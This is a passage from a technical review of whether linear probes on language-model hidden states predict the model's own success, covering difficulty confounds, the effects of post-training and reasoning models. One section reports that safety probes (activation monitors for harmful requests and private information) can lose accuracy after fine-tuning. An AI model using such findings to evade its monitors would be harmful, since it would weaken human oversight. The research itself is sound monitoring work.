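In maths, difficulty for people and difficulty for a model are different targets. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* compares them on about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Linear probes on five model set-ups had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the human ratings, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar contrast, with a correlation of up to 0.88 for human ratings of competition problems and 0.58 for school maths problems rated by how language models did on them. Some of the difference is probably noise, since a success rate measured from a few attempts is imprecise.

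For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe trained on success rates in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did, so it captures more than how hard a problem is for humans. But problems that are easy for students and hard for this model may also be hard for other language models, so the result doesn't show that the probe captures something specific to GPT-OSS-20B.

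### Recalling the wrong fact

Even a head that uses the model's own knowledge may not detect whether the answer is right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject of the question. A model might wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago because it recalls a strong association between Obama and Chicago. It might also wrongly answer Portland for Brenda Johnston, but this would be a guess, because it knows nothing about her.

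To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the tokens of the subject's name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. If the probabilities changed by more than the average for right answers, they classed the error as associated. For Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%) were associated. The researchers then trained separate classifiers to distinguish right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the classifiers' AUROCs.

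| Signal | Llama, associated errors | Llama, other errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Wikipedia page views contain no information about the model, yet they detect ordinary guesses nearly as well as the hidden state does. Much of a head's success on factual questions could therefore come from detecting how famous the subject is. Fame doesn't help detect associated errors, which mostly concern famous people and places. Associated errors made up 14% of answers in the group of subjects with the most page views and 1% in the group with the fewest.

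Some of the overlap between associated errors and right answers follows from the sorting, which selects errors where the model relied heavily on the subject. Predictions from the hidden state were also better than chance on these errors, so the hidden state carries a little more than a sign of recall. Recall is itself a fact about the model, so the overlap is stronger evidence against the idea that heads detect truth than against the idea that they detect something about the model.

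*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) reports a related result for probes that judge answers. Probes trained on the answer key often followed the model's own later verdict on an answer when the two disagreed. The part of the signal associated with the verdict transferred between maths questions and questions about film actors in all eight tests, while the part associated with the answer key did not transfer reliably and often reversed. Such a probe reads something about the model, but what it reads is closer to the model's later verdict than to whether the answer is correct.

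### Comparing models where they disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made the stricter comparison in *Masked by Consensus*. Their three main models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model and dataset, they trained linear probes on the same labels to predict whether that model's greedy answer would be right. The self-probe read the model's own hidden states at the last token of the question. The other probes read the hidden states of the other two models, or of an embedding model of similar size, as they processed the same question.

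The factual questions came from TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA, without supporting documents. The maths problems came from MATH and GSM1K, a newer set similar to GSM8K. The researchers tested every fifth layer and averaged the AUROCs.

On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. Gemma's self-probes did slightly better than the alternatives on factual questions. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best external source for predicting the other models, so Gemma may just represent questions better. In maths, the external probes matched the self-probes for every model.

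Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an effect. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. If two models each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly and are both right or both wrong on 80% of them, only 200 questions remain on which one model is right and the other is wrong.

| | Other model right | Other model wrong |
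|---|---|---|
| Target model right | 400 | 100 |
| Target model wrong | 100 | 400 |

A probe that perfectly detected whether the other model was right, and nothing else, would have an AUROC of 0.80 for the target model. It could therefore look like a good predictor of the target without any information about the target itself. The questions that could reveal this also have little effect on the overall score. AUROC compares each question the target got right with each one it got wrong, which makes 250,000 pairs here. Only 10,000 of them, or 4%, consist of two questions on which the models disagree. If a self-probe ranked those pairs better by 0.03, that alone would raise the overall AUROC by about 0.001.

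The researchers therefore scored the same probes again, using only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions. The target is right on them exactly when the other model is wrong, so a retrained external probe could predict whether the other model was right, reverse that prediction, and appear to have information about the target.

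The table gives the self-probe's AUROC minus the AUROC of the best probe on another language model. The figures come from a follow-up test that added the larger Qwen 3 32B as a possible external source.

| Target model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | +0.017 | +0.023 |
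| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | +0.002 | +0.032 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.005 | +0.016 |

On the disagreements, self-probes were ahead in all nine cases. In the main analysis, which excludes the larger model, all nine differences were statistically significant, and small neural networks gave the same result as linear probes. Ashuach and colleagues summarise the advantage as about 5%, meaning that the self-probe closes about 5% of the gap to a perfect AUROC, not that AUROC rises by five points. For Gemma on TriviaQA, AUROC rises from about 0.50 to 0.53, a gain of 0.034, which is 6.8% of the remaining 0.50.

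### What the low scores mean

Calculated from the published figures, the self-probes' AUROCs were roughly 0.74 to 0.79 on all factual questions but only 0.50 to 0.57 on those where the models disagreed. Ashuach and colleagues say the scores are lower there because models disagree on borderline questions, where success is harder to predict.

Selecting disagreements also removes most of the help that difficulty gives. Let $d$ be a question's difficulty for models in general, and suppose the log-odds of success are $a_T - b_T d$ for the target and $a_S - b_S d$ for the other model. If nothing else links their results, then

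$$\frac{P(\text{only the target is right} \mid d)}{P(\text{only the other is right} \mid d)} = e^{(a_T - a_S) - (b_T - b_S)d}$$

When difficulty affects both models equally, $b_T = b_S$ and this ratio is the same for easy and hard questions. Difficulty then doesn't help tell which model was right, and a head that reads only difficulty has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.53 therefore means that most of the probe's success on ordinary questions comes from information that doesn't distinguish the target from other models, though the probe may still be useful in practice.

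If the models differ in how quickly their success falls with difficulty, a probe's AUROC on disagreements can move away from 0.5 in either direction without any self-knowledge. This may explain some odd results on MATH, where the self-probe's score works out at about 0.66 for Gemma and 0.38 for Llama. The difference between two probes' scores on the same questions is more informative than either score alone.

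The test behind that difference is also somewhat biased against external probes. An external probe may have learned to use signs that the other model will succeed, which helps when the models usually agree. On questions where they disagree, those signs lead to wrong predictions. The perfect detector of the other model's success, which scored 0.80 on all questions, would score 0 on these. A self-probe can therefore be ahead partly because those signs lower the external probe's score.

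The result still implies that hidden states contain some model-specific information. If they contained only features of the question, nothing would mislead the external probe, and the hidden states of whichever model represented questions best would give the best predictions for every model. Instead, each model's own hidden states best predicted its success. But the size of their lead isn't a clean measure of how much information a model's hidden states contain about its own success.

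Ashuach and colleagues consider another objection, that harder questions might change the hidden states in a way that favours self-probes. They reply that such a change should lower all the probes' scores about equally, whereas the external probes' scores fell more. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the external probes' scores would fall more anyway for the reason just given.

The pattern across layers is better evidence that the heads read the model's own knowledge. On factual questions, the self-probe's lead was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. One would expect this if early layers mainly represent the question and later ones retrieve what this model has stored about it. Using the best layer instead of the average over layers raised the leads on disagreements to between 0.030 and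 0.081 for the three main models. Qwen 3 32B also had a lead on TriviaQA and HotpotQA when averaged over layers, but none on Mintaka.

This pattern did not appear in maths. On MATH, the self-probe's lead was around zero at every depth and slightly negative on average for all the models. On GSM1K, external probes did better at most layers. The MATH result is more reliable because each pair of models disagreed on 2,500 to 3,000 problems, compared with only 142 to 216 on GSM1K. The GSM1K disagreements are too few to rule out a self-probe advantage of the size found for factual questions.

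### How far "self-knowledge" is the right word

For factual questions, the term "self-knowledge" is partly right. The 2022 experiments, the lead on disagreements and the growth of that lead through the layers all suggest that the hidden states carry some information about what this particular model can recall. But a head mostly relies on information that applies to many models, such as how well known a person or place is.

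To estimate how much familiarity matters, Ashuach and colleagues also reduced each question to "This text discusses" followed by a list of its names and nouns, and trained probes on the hidden states. These probes recovered 54% of the original probe's AUROC above chance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. Familiarity depends partly on the model, since one model's training data may include more about rodeos than another's. But it is much simpler than knowing the answer, and it isn't enough to distinguish Obama's birthplace from the city where he made his career.

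For maths, the evidence so far favours difficulty over the model's own knowledge. The names and nouns recovered 76% of the probe's performance above chance on MATH, probably because terms such as "eigenvalue" indicate the topic and level. They recovered none of it on GSM1K. Ashuach and colleagues think that success in maths depends on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can read.

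The timing of the prediction may also matter. A short factual answer depends largely on recall, which may already be under way at the last token of the question. Their models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working before giving a maths answer, and many of the mistakes specific to one model may happen in that working. A question-only head makes its prediction before those mistakes occur. For a head that reads the working, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) removes question difficulty completely as a factor by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

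Exam questions fall somewhere between these cases. MMLU mixes recall with calculation, and Xiao and colleagues' results are consistent with a home advantage of at most about 0.01 AUROC. They did not score the question-only predictors separately on disagreements, where a small advantage would be easier to see.

For code, this question is still open. Di Cicco's probe kept most of its AUROC after he removed the effect of prompt length, but prompt length is only one sign of difficulty. A much better test would be to score probes on several models' hidden states, using only the tasks where exactly one model's program passes.

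## Does the signal survive preference tuning and other post-training?

Post-training changes how a model answers, how often it is right and sometimes whether it answers at all. The models behind the original P(IK) heads had no post-training. The evidence so far suggests that information about correctness usually remains in the hidden states after post-training, even when the output probabilities become misleading. However, much of this evidence comes from probes that evaluate statements or extract other kinds of information, and only a little comes from heads that use only the question.

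### Inflated probabilities, intact hidden states

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick test on a model they had tuned with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities for multiple-choice options were badly calibrated on three sets of questions, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on all three. They were not surprised by the poor calibration, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward.

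Tuning could make a model overconfident without any loss of information. Suppose the original model gives two options probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the first option is right 70% of the time. If tuning multiplies the final hidden state by 2.5, the logits grow by the same factor, and the probabilities become 0.89 and 0.11. The model is now overconfident, but a temperature of 2.5 restores the original probabilities. A linear head trained on the tuned model could make the same predictions as before with its weights divided by 2.5.

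The 2022 test covered only output probabilities, so it doesn't show that a trained head would still work after tuning. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

It is hard to tell how large the distortion is in current models. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mechanism is also unclear. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied "entropy neurons", which make a model more or less confident without changing which token it ranks first. These neurons were nearly the same before and after post-training, so they can't explain the change in confidence.

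In Orgad and colleagues' 2024 results for Mistral 7B, given earlier, the minimum token probability ranked TriviaQA answers less well after instruction tuning, with its AUROC falling from 0.85 to 0.74. Newly trained probes did about as well on TriviaQA as before tuning. On maths, however, the AUROC of the probe at the end of the question fell from 0.83 to 0.72.

Post-training could also damage both signals. A reward for good answers doesn't directly train the model to keep features that distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. If the final hidden state loses those features, the logits lose them too. Tuning can also introduce new causes of failure that arise only while the model is writing its answer, too late for a question-only head to detect.

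### Three tests for a tuned model

Researchers can test a head after post-training in three ways:

- **Train a new head** on the tuned model's hidden states and graded answers. This tests whether the information is still there.
- **Reuse the old head** without changing it. This tests whether the information is still in the same place and on the same scale.
- **Recalibrate the old head** by keeping its weights and refitting only the conversion from score to probability. This tests whether the old ranking is still good, even if the probabilities are wrong.

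All three tests need graded answers from the tuned model, because tuning may have changed its expected accuracy. For example, a model that used to guess the answer to a question correctly 30% of the time may now reply that it doesn't know. Its expected accuracy on that question is then 0, so the old labels are wrong.

To see why the tests can disagree, suppose that tuning adds the same vector $d$ to every hidden state. The old head's log-odds become

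$$w^\top(h+d) + b = (w^\top h + b) + w^\top d$$

Every score moves by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and recalibration corrects the probabilities. Suppose instead that tuning rotates the hidden states, replacing $h$ with $Rh$. The old head then computes $w^\top Rh$, which may be only weakly related to $w^\top h$. In two dimensions, a quarter turn moves the hidden state $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, so a head that reads only the first number gets 0 instead of 2. But a new head with weights $Rw$ recovers the old score exactly, since $(Rw)^\top Rh = w^\top h$.

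| Effect of tuning on hidden states | Old head | Old head, recalibrated | New head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same vector to all of them | Good ranking, wrong probabilities | Works | Works |
| Rotates them | May fail | May fail | Works |
| Removes the information | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Nobody appears to have run all three tests with a question-only head on the base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions of one model. Several studies have run one or two of these tests with other kinds of probe.

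### A reported loss of signal

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, concluded that some kinds of post-training remove information about uncertainty from the hidden states. They studied models trained to write out long reasoning before answering, and grouped them by training method. Some had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, followed by reinforcement learning. Others had only one of the two.

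The researchers first measured how often the models answered factual questions correctly. The four models trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gained 2 to 4 percentage points on TriviaQA over their non-reasoning counterparts. The three with reinforcement learning alone lost 6 to 30 points. The five with supervised fine-tuning alone ranged from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 2, although all five had lower average scores across TriviaQA and SimpleQA than their counterparts.

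For the probing experiment, the researchers trained new question-only heads on the hidden state at the last token of TriviaQA questions to predict whether the model's answer would be right. They held out 20% of the questions for testing. The table shows probe accuracy alongside the accuracy of the models' own answers, which the researchers report separately. The last column is calculated from the answer accuracy. All figures are percentages.

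| Reasoning model | Training | Probe accuracy, counterpart → reasoning model | Answer accuracy, counterpart → reasoning model | Always predicting the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | Both | 68.1 → 70.8 | 68.1 → 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Both | 61.1 → 65.1 | 61.1 → 65.1 | 65.1 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 54.5 → 34.4 | 54.5 → 34.4 | 65.6 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 53.9 → 15.5 | 45.4 → 15.5 | 84.5 |
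| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 63.2 → 47.2 | 63.2 → 47.2 | 52.8 |

Nine of the ten probe accuracies match the models' answer accuracies to one decimal place, probably because the table of probe results repeats the answer accuracies by mistake. A head that always predicted success would also score close to the answer accuracy, but the two figures would typically differ by about half a percentage point, because the held-out questions are a random sample of about 3,600. Yao and colleagues take the falls in the last three rows as evidence that the models lost information about uncertainty, but the falls don't show this if the table is wrong.

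Even if the figures are real, they don't show a loss of information. Reversing the output of a head that is right 15.5% of the time on a yes-or-no prediction would make it right 84.5% of the time. Changes in answer accuracy are enough to explain every difference except part of MiMo's, where the counterpart's two figures are inconsistent. The Qwen3-32B row doesn't test post-training, since it compares the same model with its reasoning mode off and on.

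The study's results on output calibration don't have this problem. The researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as the model's confidence. The ECE fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-Z1-32B, but rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers class Qwen3-14B as having supervised fine-tuning only. These results are based on how consistent the answers are, so they don't measure what a trained head could detect.

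Other heads do work on post-trained models. Yang and colleagues' probes ranked TriviaQA questions well on three such models, and the next section covers probes on Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The closest comparison comes from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose six models include DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, a reasoning model made by supervised fine-tuning alone. Their direction had an AUROC of 0.735 for this model on TriviaQA, so supervised fine-tuning evidently doesn't always destroy the signal. Like Yao and colleagues, they read the model at the end of the question, so reading position can't explain why the two results disagree. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites similar results by Yuan and colleagues, who could predict correctness in instruction-tuned models and in another distilled reasoning model.

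The choice of metric and the apparent reporting error therefore best explain the conflict. Still, the signal may really weaken in models trained with reinforcement learning alone. Yao and colleagues found that 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong TriviaQA answers involved repeating the same flawed reasoning, compared with 5.8% of GLM-Z1-32B's. The final answer didn't match the reasoning in another 4.3% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers and 1.0% of GLM-Z1-32B's. A question-only head may struggle to predict such failures. Scoring heads on these models by AUROC would test this.

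### New probes at each stage of training

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained new probes on four versions of OLMo-3, an open model with checkpoints released from each stage of training. The versions were the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the final model. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

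The probes classified short statements as true or false. One true statement was "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and its false versions named the Marine Corps or another wrong answer. With a million labelled statements, supervised fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.889 to about 0.904 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.928 to 0.938 for the 32-billion-parameter model. DPO and the remaining training changed these figures by at most 0.002.

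Post-training helped more when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labels, the smaller model's AUROC rose from 0.79 to between 0.84 and 0.86. Wu and Wei also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at seven sizes, and the tuned version did better at every size. Some of the gain may come from the prompt format, because they presented every statement as a user's message, which is familiar to a tuned model but not to a base model.

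These probes detect whether a statement is true, not whether the model would produce the right answer itself. A model may recognise a fact when it is stated and still fail to recall it. The results show that preference tuning didn't erase factual information from OLMo-3's hidden states, but a P(IK) head could still behave differently.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) found a similar pattern in OLMo-2-7B. Each prompt listed several pairs of names and tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about which task went with one of the names. The study used a probe at the end of the prompt to predict the right task.

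| OLMo-2-7B version | Model's errors out of 400 | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 194 | 0.787 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 58 | 0.953 |
| After DPO | 49 | Little further change |
| Final, after reinforcement learning | 48 | Little further change |

The answer is always in the prompt, so this experiment tests whether the model can keep track of what it has just read rather than recall stored knowledge. The probe also predicts the answer itself, not the model's chance of getting it right. Supervised fine-tuning made the model much better at the task, which may explain the rise in probe accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that the data and analysis code for these stages are not yet public. Even so, in both the OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 results, the main change comes with supervised fine-tuning, and later preference tuning has little effect on what a newly trained probe can detect.

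Some forms of post-training may even help a correctness signal transfer to new datasets. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes trained on one dataset and tested on others. On new datasets, Llama's probes kept 81% of their lead over a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome, while Gemma's and Qwen's probes did worse than that baseline on average. The paper links the difference to a stage of Llama 3's post-training that targets factual accuracy and refusals. But the three models also differ in pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that stage.

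### Old heads on tuned models

Reusing a head would save training a new one after every update. Du and colleagues tested whether reuse works for difference-of-means probes that judge whether statements are true. They trained probes on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied them to two post-trained versions. On the final Instruct version, the base-model probes averaged 93.2% accuracy over six datasets, compared with 92.7% for probes trained on that version, so the direction for truth had hardly changed.

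Post-training did move the direction for refusing harmful requests. Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction from its hidden states cut refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction from those states left refusals at 95%. Post-training may also teach a model when to say it doesn't know, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that such replies strongly correlate with the score from their correctness direction. If tuning changes when a model says it doesn't know, it may also change the direction that predicts whether it will answer correctly.

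*Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) provides some of the closest evidence for heads that predict a model's own correctness. It uses a linear probe to predict whether a model calling an external tool, such as a search function, is about to write a correct value. The probe had an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the token's log probability, and still reached 0.982 at the next training checkpoint. That is encouraging, but consecutive checkpoints may differ far less than a base model and its final post-trained version.

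Studies of safety probes give mixed results on larger changes to a model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, in all four model families tested, probes that detect requests a model should refuse worked about as well on instruction-tuned and distilled reasoning models as on the base models from which those models were made. The angle between the old and new directions poorly predicted whether a probe would still work, so anyone who wants to reuse a head has to test it.

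Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found more damage after further fine-tuning of two instruction-tuned models. Duan trained probes to detect properties such as harmful requests and private information, then left the probes unchanged while the models changed. After fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, the median AUROC fell by 0.037, and AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests. Storing the models' parameters at lower precision caused falls that large in only 2% of tests.

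Newly trained probes recovered most of the lost performance in Duan's experiments. Realigning the updated model's hidden states with the original ones, without any labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The information was mostly still present in the hidden states but encoded differently. The loss varied with what the probe was meant to detect. Performance fell sharply in 57% of tests for private information and 8% of tests for refusals.

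Ravulapalli and Chadha studied a model during reinforcement learning on writing code, comparing a probe trained beforehand with probes retrained at each checkpoint. Accuracy at identifying the right item in the prompt fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with the original probe but only to 0.792 with the retrained ones, so retraining recovered about half of the loss. The remaining drop might mean that the model lost some information, or only that the information became harder to read with a linear probe. Their other measurements of retrained probes during code training showed no clear trend.

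Recalibrating an old head is the least studied of the three tests, although post-training can change a model's success rate a great deal. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), the base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.880 on a test of factual recall and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.59. Suppose a model's success rate fell by this much and the assumptions behind the Bayes correction described earlier held. The old head's odds would then need multiplying by

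$$\frac{0.59/0.41}{0.88/0.12} = 0.196$$

A prediction of 0.80 (odds of 4) would become 0.44. Without the correction, the head would be far too confident even if its ranking were as good as before. As with a new dataset, fitting the correction to graded answers is safer than using the formula.

### Tuning can change internal confidence

Post-training may also alter how confident a model is internally. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in the hidden states of Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model is on course to succeed. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. They took the first paragraph written after the player had discovered the rule and separately averaged the hidden states from before and after the text satisfied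 it. The value axis is the difference between the two averages.

On competition maths problems, positions along this axis predicted whether Qwen would call its own answer correct, with an AUROC above 0.75. This AUROC does not measure how well the axis predicts whether the answer is actually correct. Pushing the hidden states towards higher value made the model more likely to endorse its answer and less likely to go back and correct itself. This is evidence that the model uses this direction, or something close to it, to determine whether to continue.

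The researchers then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model to each prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", over a few alternatives. The preferred word had the highest value in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards, although the training objective didn't include value. The effect also spread to an unrelated task. When asked to use their preferred words as names in programs, the tuned models wrote fewer comments and shorter solutions, as they did when the researchers raised the value directly. Preference tuning can therefore raise internal confidence for reasons unrelated to whether an answer is right.

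Supervised fine-tuning on school maths problems or science questions raised the value of correct answers to held-out questions from the same benchmark, but not to questions from another maths benchmark. This increase could be justified if the model had also become more accurate on the familiar benchmark. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the two changes, so we can't tell whether the model became better calibrated or just more confident.

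They also measured the axis just before the model began to answer, where a question-only head would read it. Across 55,000 prompts from a public chatbot site, the post-trained model had high values for narrowly specified tasks, such as extracting a figure from a passage, and low values for politically sensitive questions, such as "is Taiwan China?" The base model did not show these patterns. If an old P(IK) head relied partly on this direction, its scores for such questions could change after tuning even if the model answered them as well as before.

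## Can success be predicted when a model reasons before answering?

For a short trivia answer, a question-only head reads the model's hidden state just before the answer begins. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so the hidden state at the end of the question comes before most of the work. Researchers can also read the hidden state partway through the reasoning, or between the reasoning and the final answer. The model has to generate more tokens before a later reading, so reading later is only worthwhile if it improves the prediction.

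The most that later reading can gain follows from a short formula. Let $V_t$ be the chance that the model ends with a right answer, given the question and the first $t$ tokens of its reasoning. Before any reasoning, $V_0$ is the expected accuracy $\mu$. Averaged over everything the model might write, $V_t$ still equals $\mu$, and the variance of correctness splits into two parts:

$$\mu(1-\mu) = \text{Var}(V_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_t(1-V_t)\big]$$

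The left side is the lowest squared error a question-only head can have against single answers. The last term is the lowest error for a head given $t$ tokens of reasoning. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts. After 100 tokens, half of the attempts have taken an approach that works 90% of the time, and the rest have taken one that works 10% of the time. The lowest possible error then falls from 0.25 to 0.09. If the first 100 tokens only restate the problem, it stays at 0.25.

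### Before the reasoning

On some tasks, the reasoning changes little. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies models that forecast news events. The main model is Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning to give a short answer and a probability. In one question, the model must predict which court will hold a rapper's first hearing on a terror charge. Most prompts also include five news articles.

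Probes at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe the researchers chose reads the model late in its reasoning and also had an AUROC of 0.76, as did the model's stated confidence. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time.

The researchers also made a 32-billion-parameter version answer immediately by inserting an empty block of reasoning after the prompt. On 67% of the test questions, this answer matched the most common answer after normal reasoning. Stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90), and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins. The small gain in accuracy supports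 this, but the answers differed on a third of the test questions, and on 36% and 44% of those in two sets from Al Jazeera.

A small classifier can reduce token use by deciding whether the model should answer at once or reason first. A single forced pass gives a probability for each of the model's eight most likely answers, and the classifier uses the entropy of these probabilities and a few similar numbers. This saved 30% to 47% of the generated tokens, with accuracy within about one point of always reasoning.

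This result is easier to achieve than it sounds. Never reasoning would lower the test-set score by only 1.9 points, so skipping reasoning on a random 47% of questions would lower it by about 0.9 points. The researchers report that their classifier beat random skipping, but there was little room for improvement. The classifier also reads output probabilities rather than hidden states, so its success isn't evidence for self-knowledge heads.

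A P(IK) head may be the wrong tool for deciding when to skip reasoning. That decision depends on how much the chance of success would rise with reasoning, and a question can have a low P(IK) both with and without it. Sarfati and colleagues found that stated confidence was little help in making this decision, because it tracked how hard a question was.

Early prediction is also easier for forecasting questions, because more reasoning won't supply a deciding fact that is in neither the prompt nor the model's memory. In competition maths, the model often has to work out the answer, and it can make many mistakes while doing so.

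### At each intermediate answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "wait", and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to judge whether these intermediate answers were correct. They split each model's reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find and grade the answer in each part. The probe read the model's last layer at the end of each part. They tried both linear probes and small neural networks, and many of the probes they selected were linear.

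They tested six open reasoning models on three maths datasets and KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles. On the dataset each probe was trained on, the researchers report AUROCs above 0.7 and ECEs below 0.1, but in their results at least one AUROC is 0.67 and three of the 24 ECEs are 0.13 or 0.14.

The table shows how probes for one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, did on other datasets. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the ECE.

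| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

As with question-only heads, ranking transferred better than calibration. The logic probe ranked AIME answers best of the three but had the worst ECE there. But the AIME figures are imprecise because the test set was one year's competition.

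Zhang and colleagues then used the MATH probe to stop the reasoning at the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model generated 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping, a difference of two problems out of 500. With a threshold of 0.9, the model generated 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy was unchanged. Stopping with the probe was more accurate than stopping after a fixed number of answers, at 87.4% compared with about 82.5% for roughly the same number of tokens.

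They also tried to predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a part, 69% at the halfway point and 79% at the end. But by the second part, the model has usually already answered the same problem, so the probe could be detecting whether that earlier answer was correct instead of predicting whether the next one will be.

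### Before any answer appears

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how easily an answer can leak into such a test. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The model is given a few facts and rules about things like engines and valves, and must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In an early version of the experiment, the probe read everything up to the line marked as the final answer. A later check found that the correct conclusion already appeared in that text in 56% of the attempts.

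The new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded attempts that had already stated an answer by then. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.758 on 412 held-out attempts, 45 of them wrong. The mean and minimum log probabilities of the 48 tokens gave only 0.515. The hidden states therefore held a signal of success before the model had given an answer.

Much of that signal is also in the visible text. DeBERTa-v3-large, a separate language model fine-tuned on the question and the same 48 tokens, had an AUROC of 0.770. Its small difference from the probe could easily be due to chance. The comparison also depends on which answer is graded, because Ouro often keeps writing after it answers. When the study graded the first final answer instead of the last, the probe scored 0.777 and DeBERTa only 0.523.

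Question difficulty also explains part of the result. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, token log probabilities combined with facts such as prompt length and the number of proof steps had an AUROC of 0.681, almost the same as the probe's 0.683. Combining them with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain included zero (−0.006 to 0.109).

Comparing a right and a wrong attempt at the same question rules out difficulty as an explanation. The probe gave the right attempt a higher score in 74% of 73 held-out pairs from the second set, with an interval of 64% to 83%. DeBERTa did so in 72%, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies in 75%. So there is a signal beyond difficulty, but again it is available from the text.

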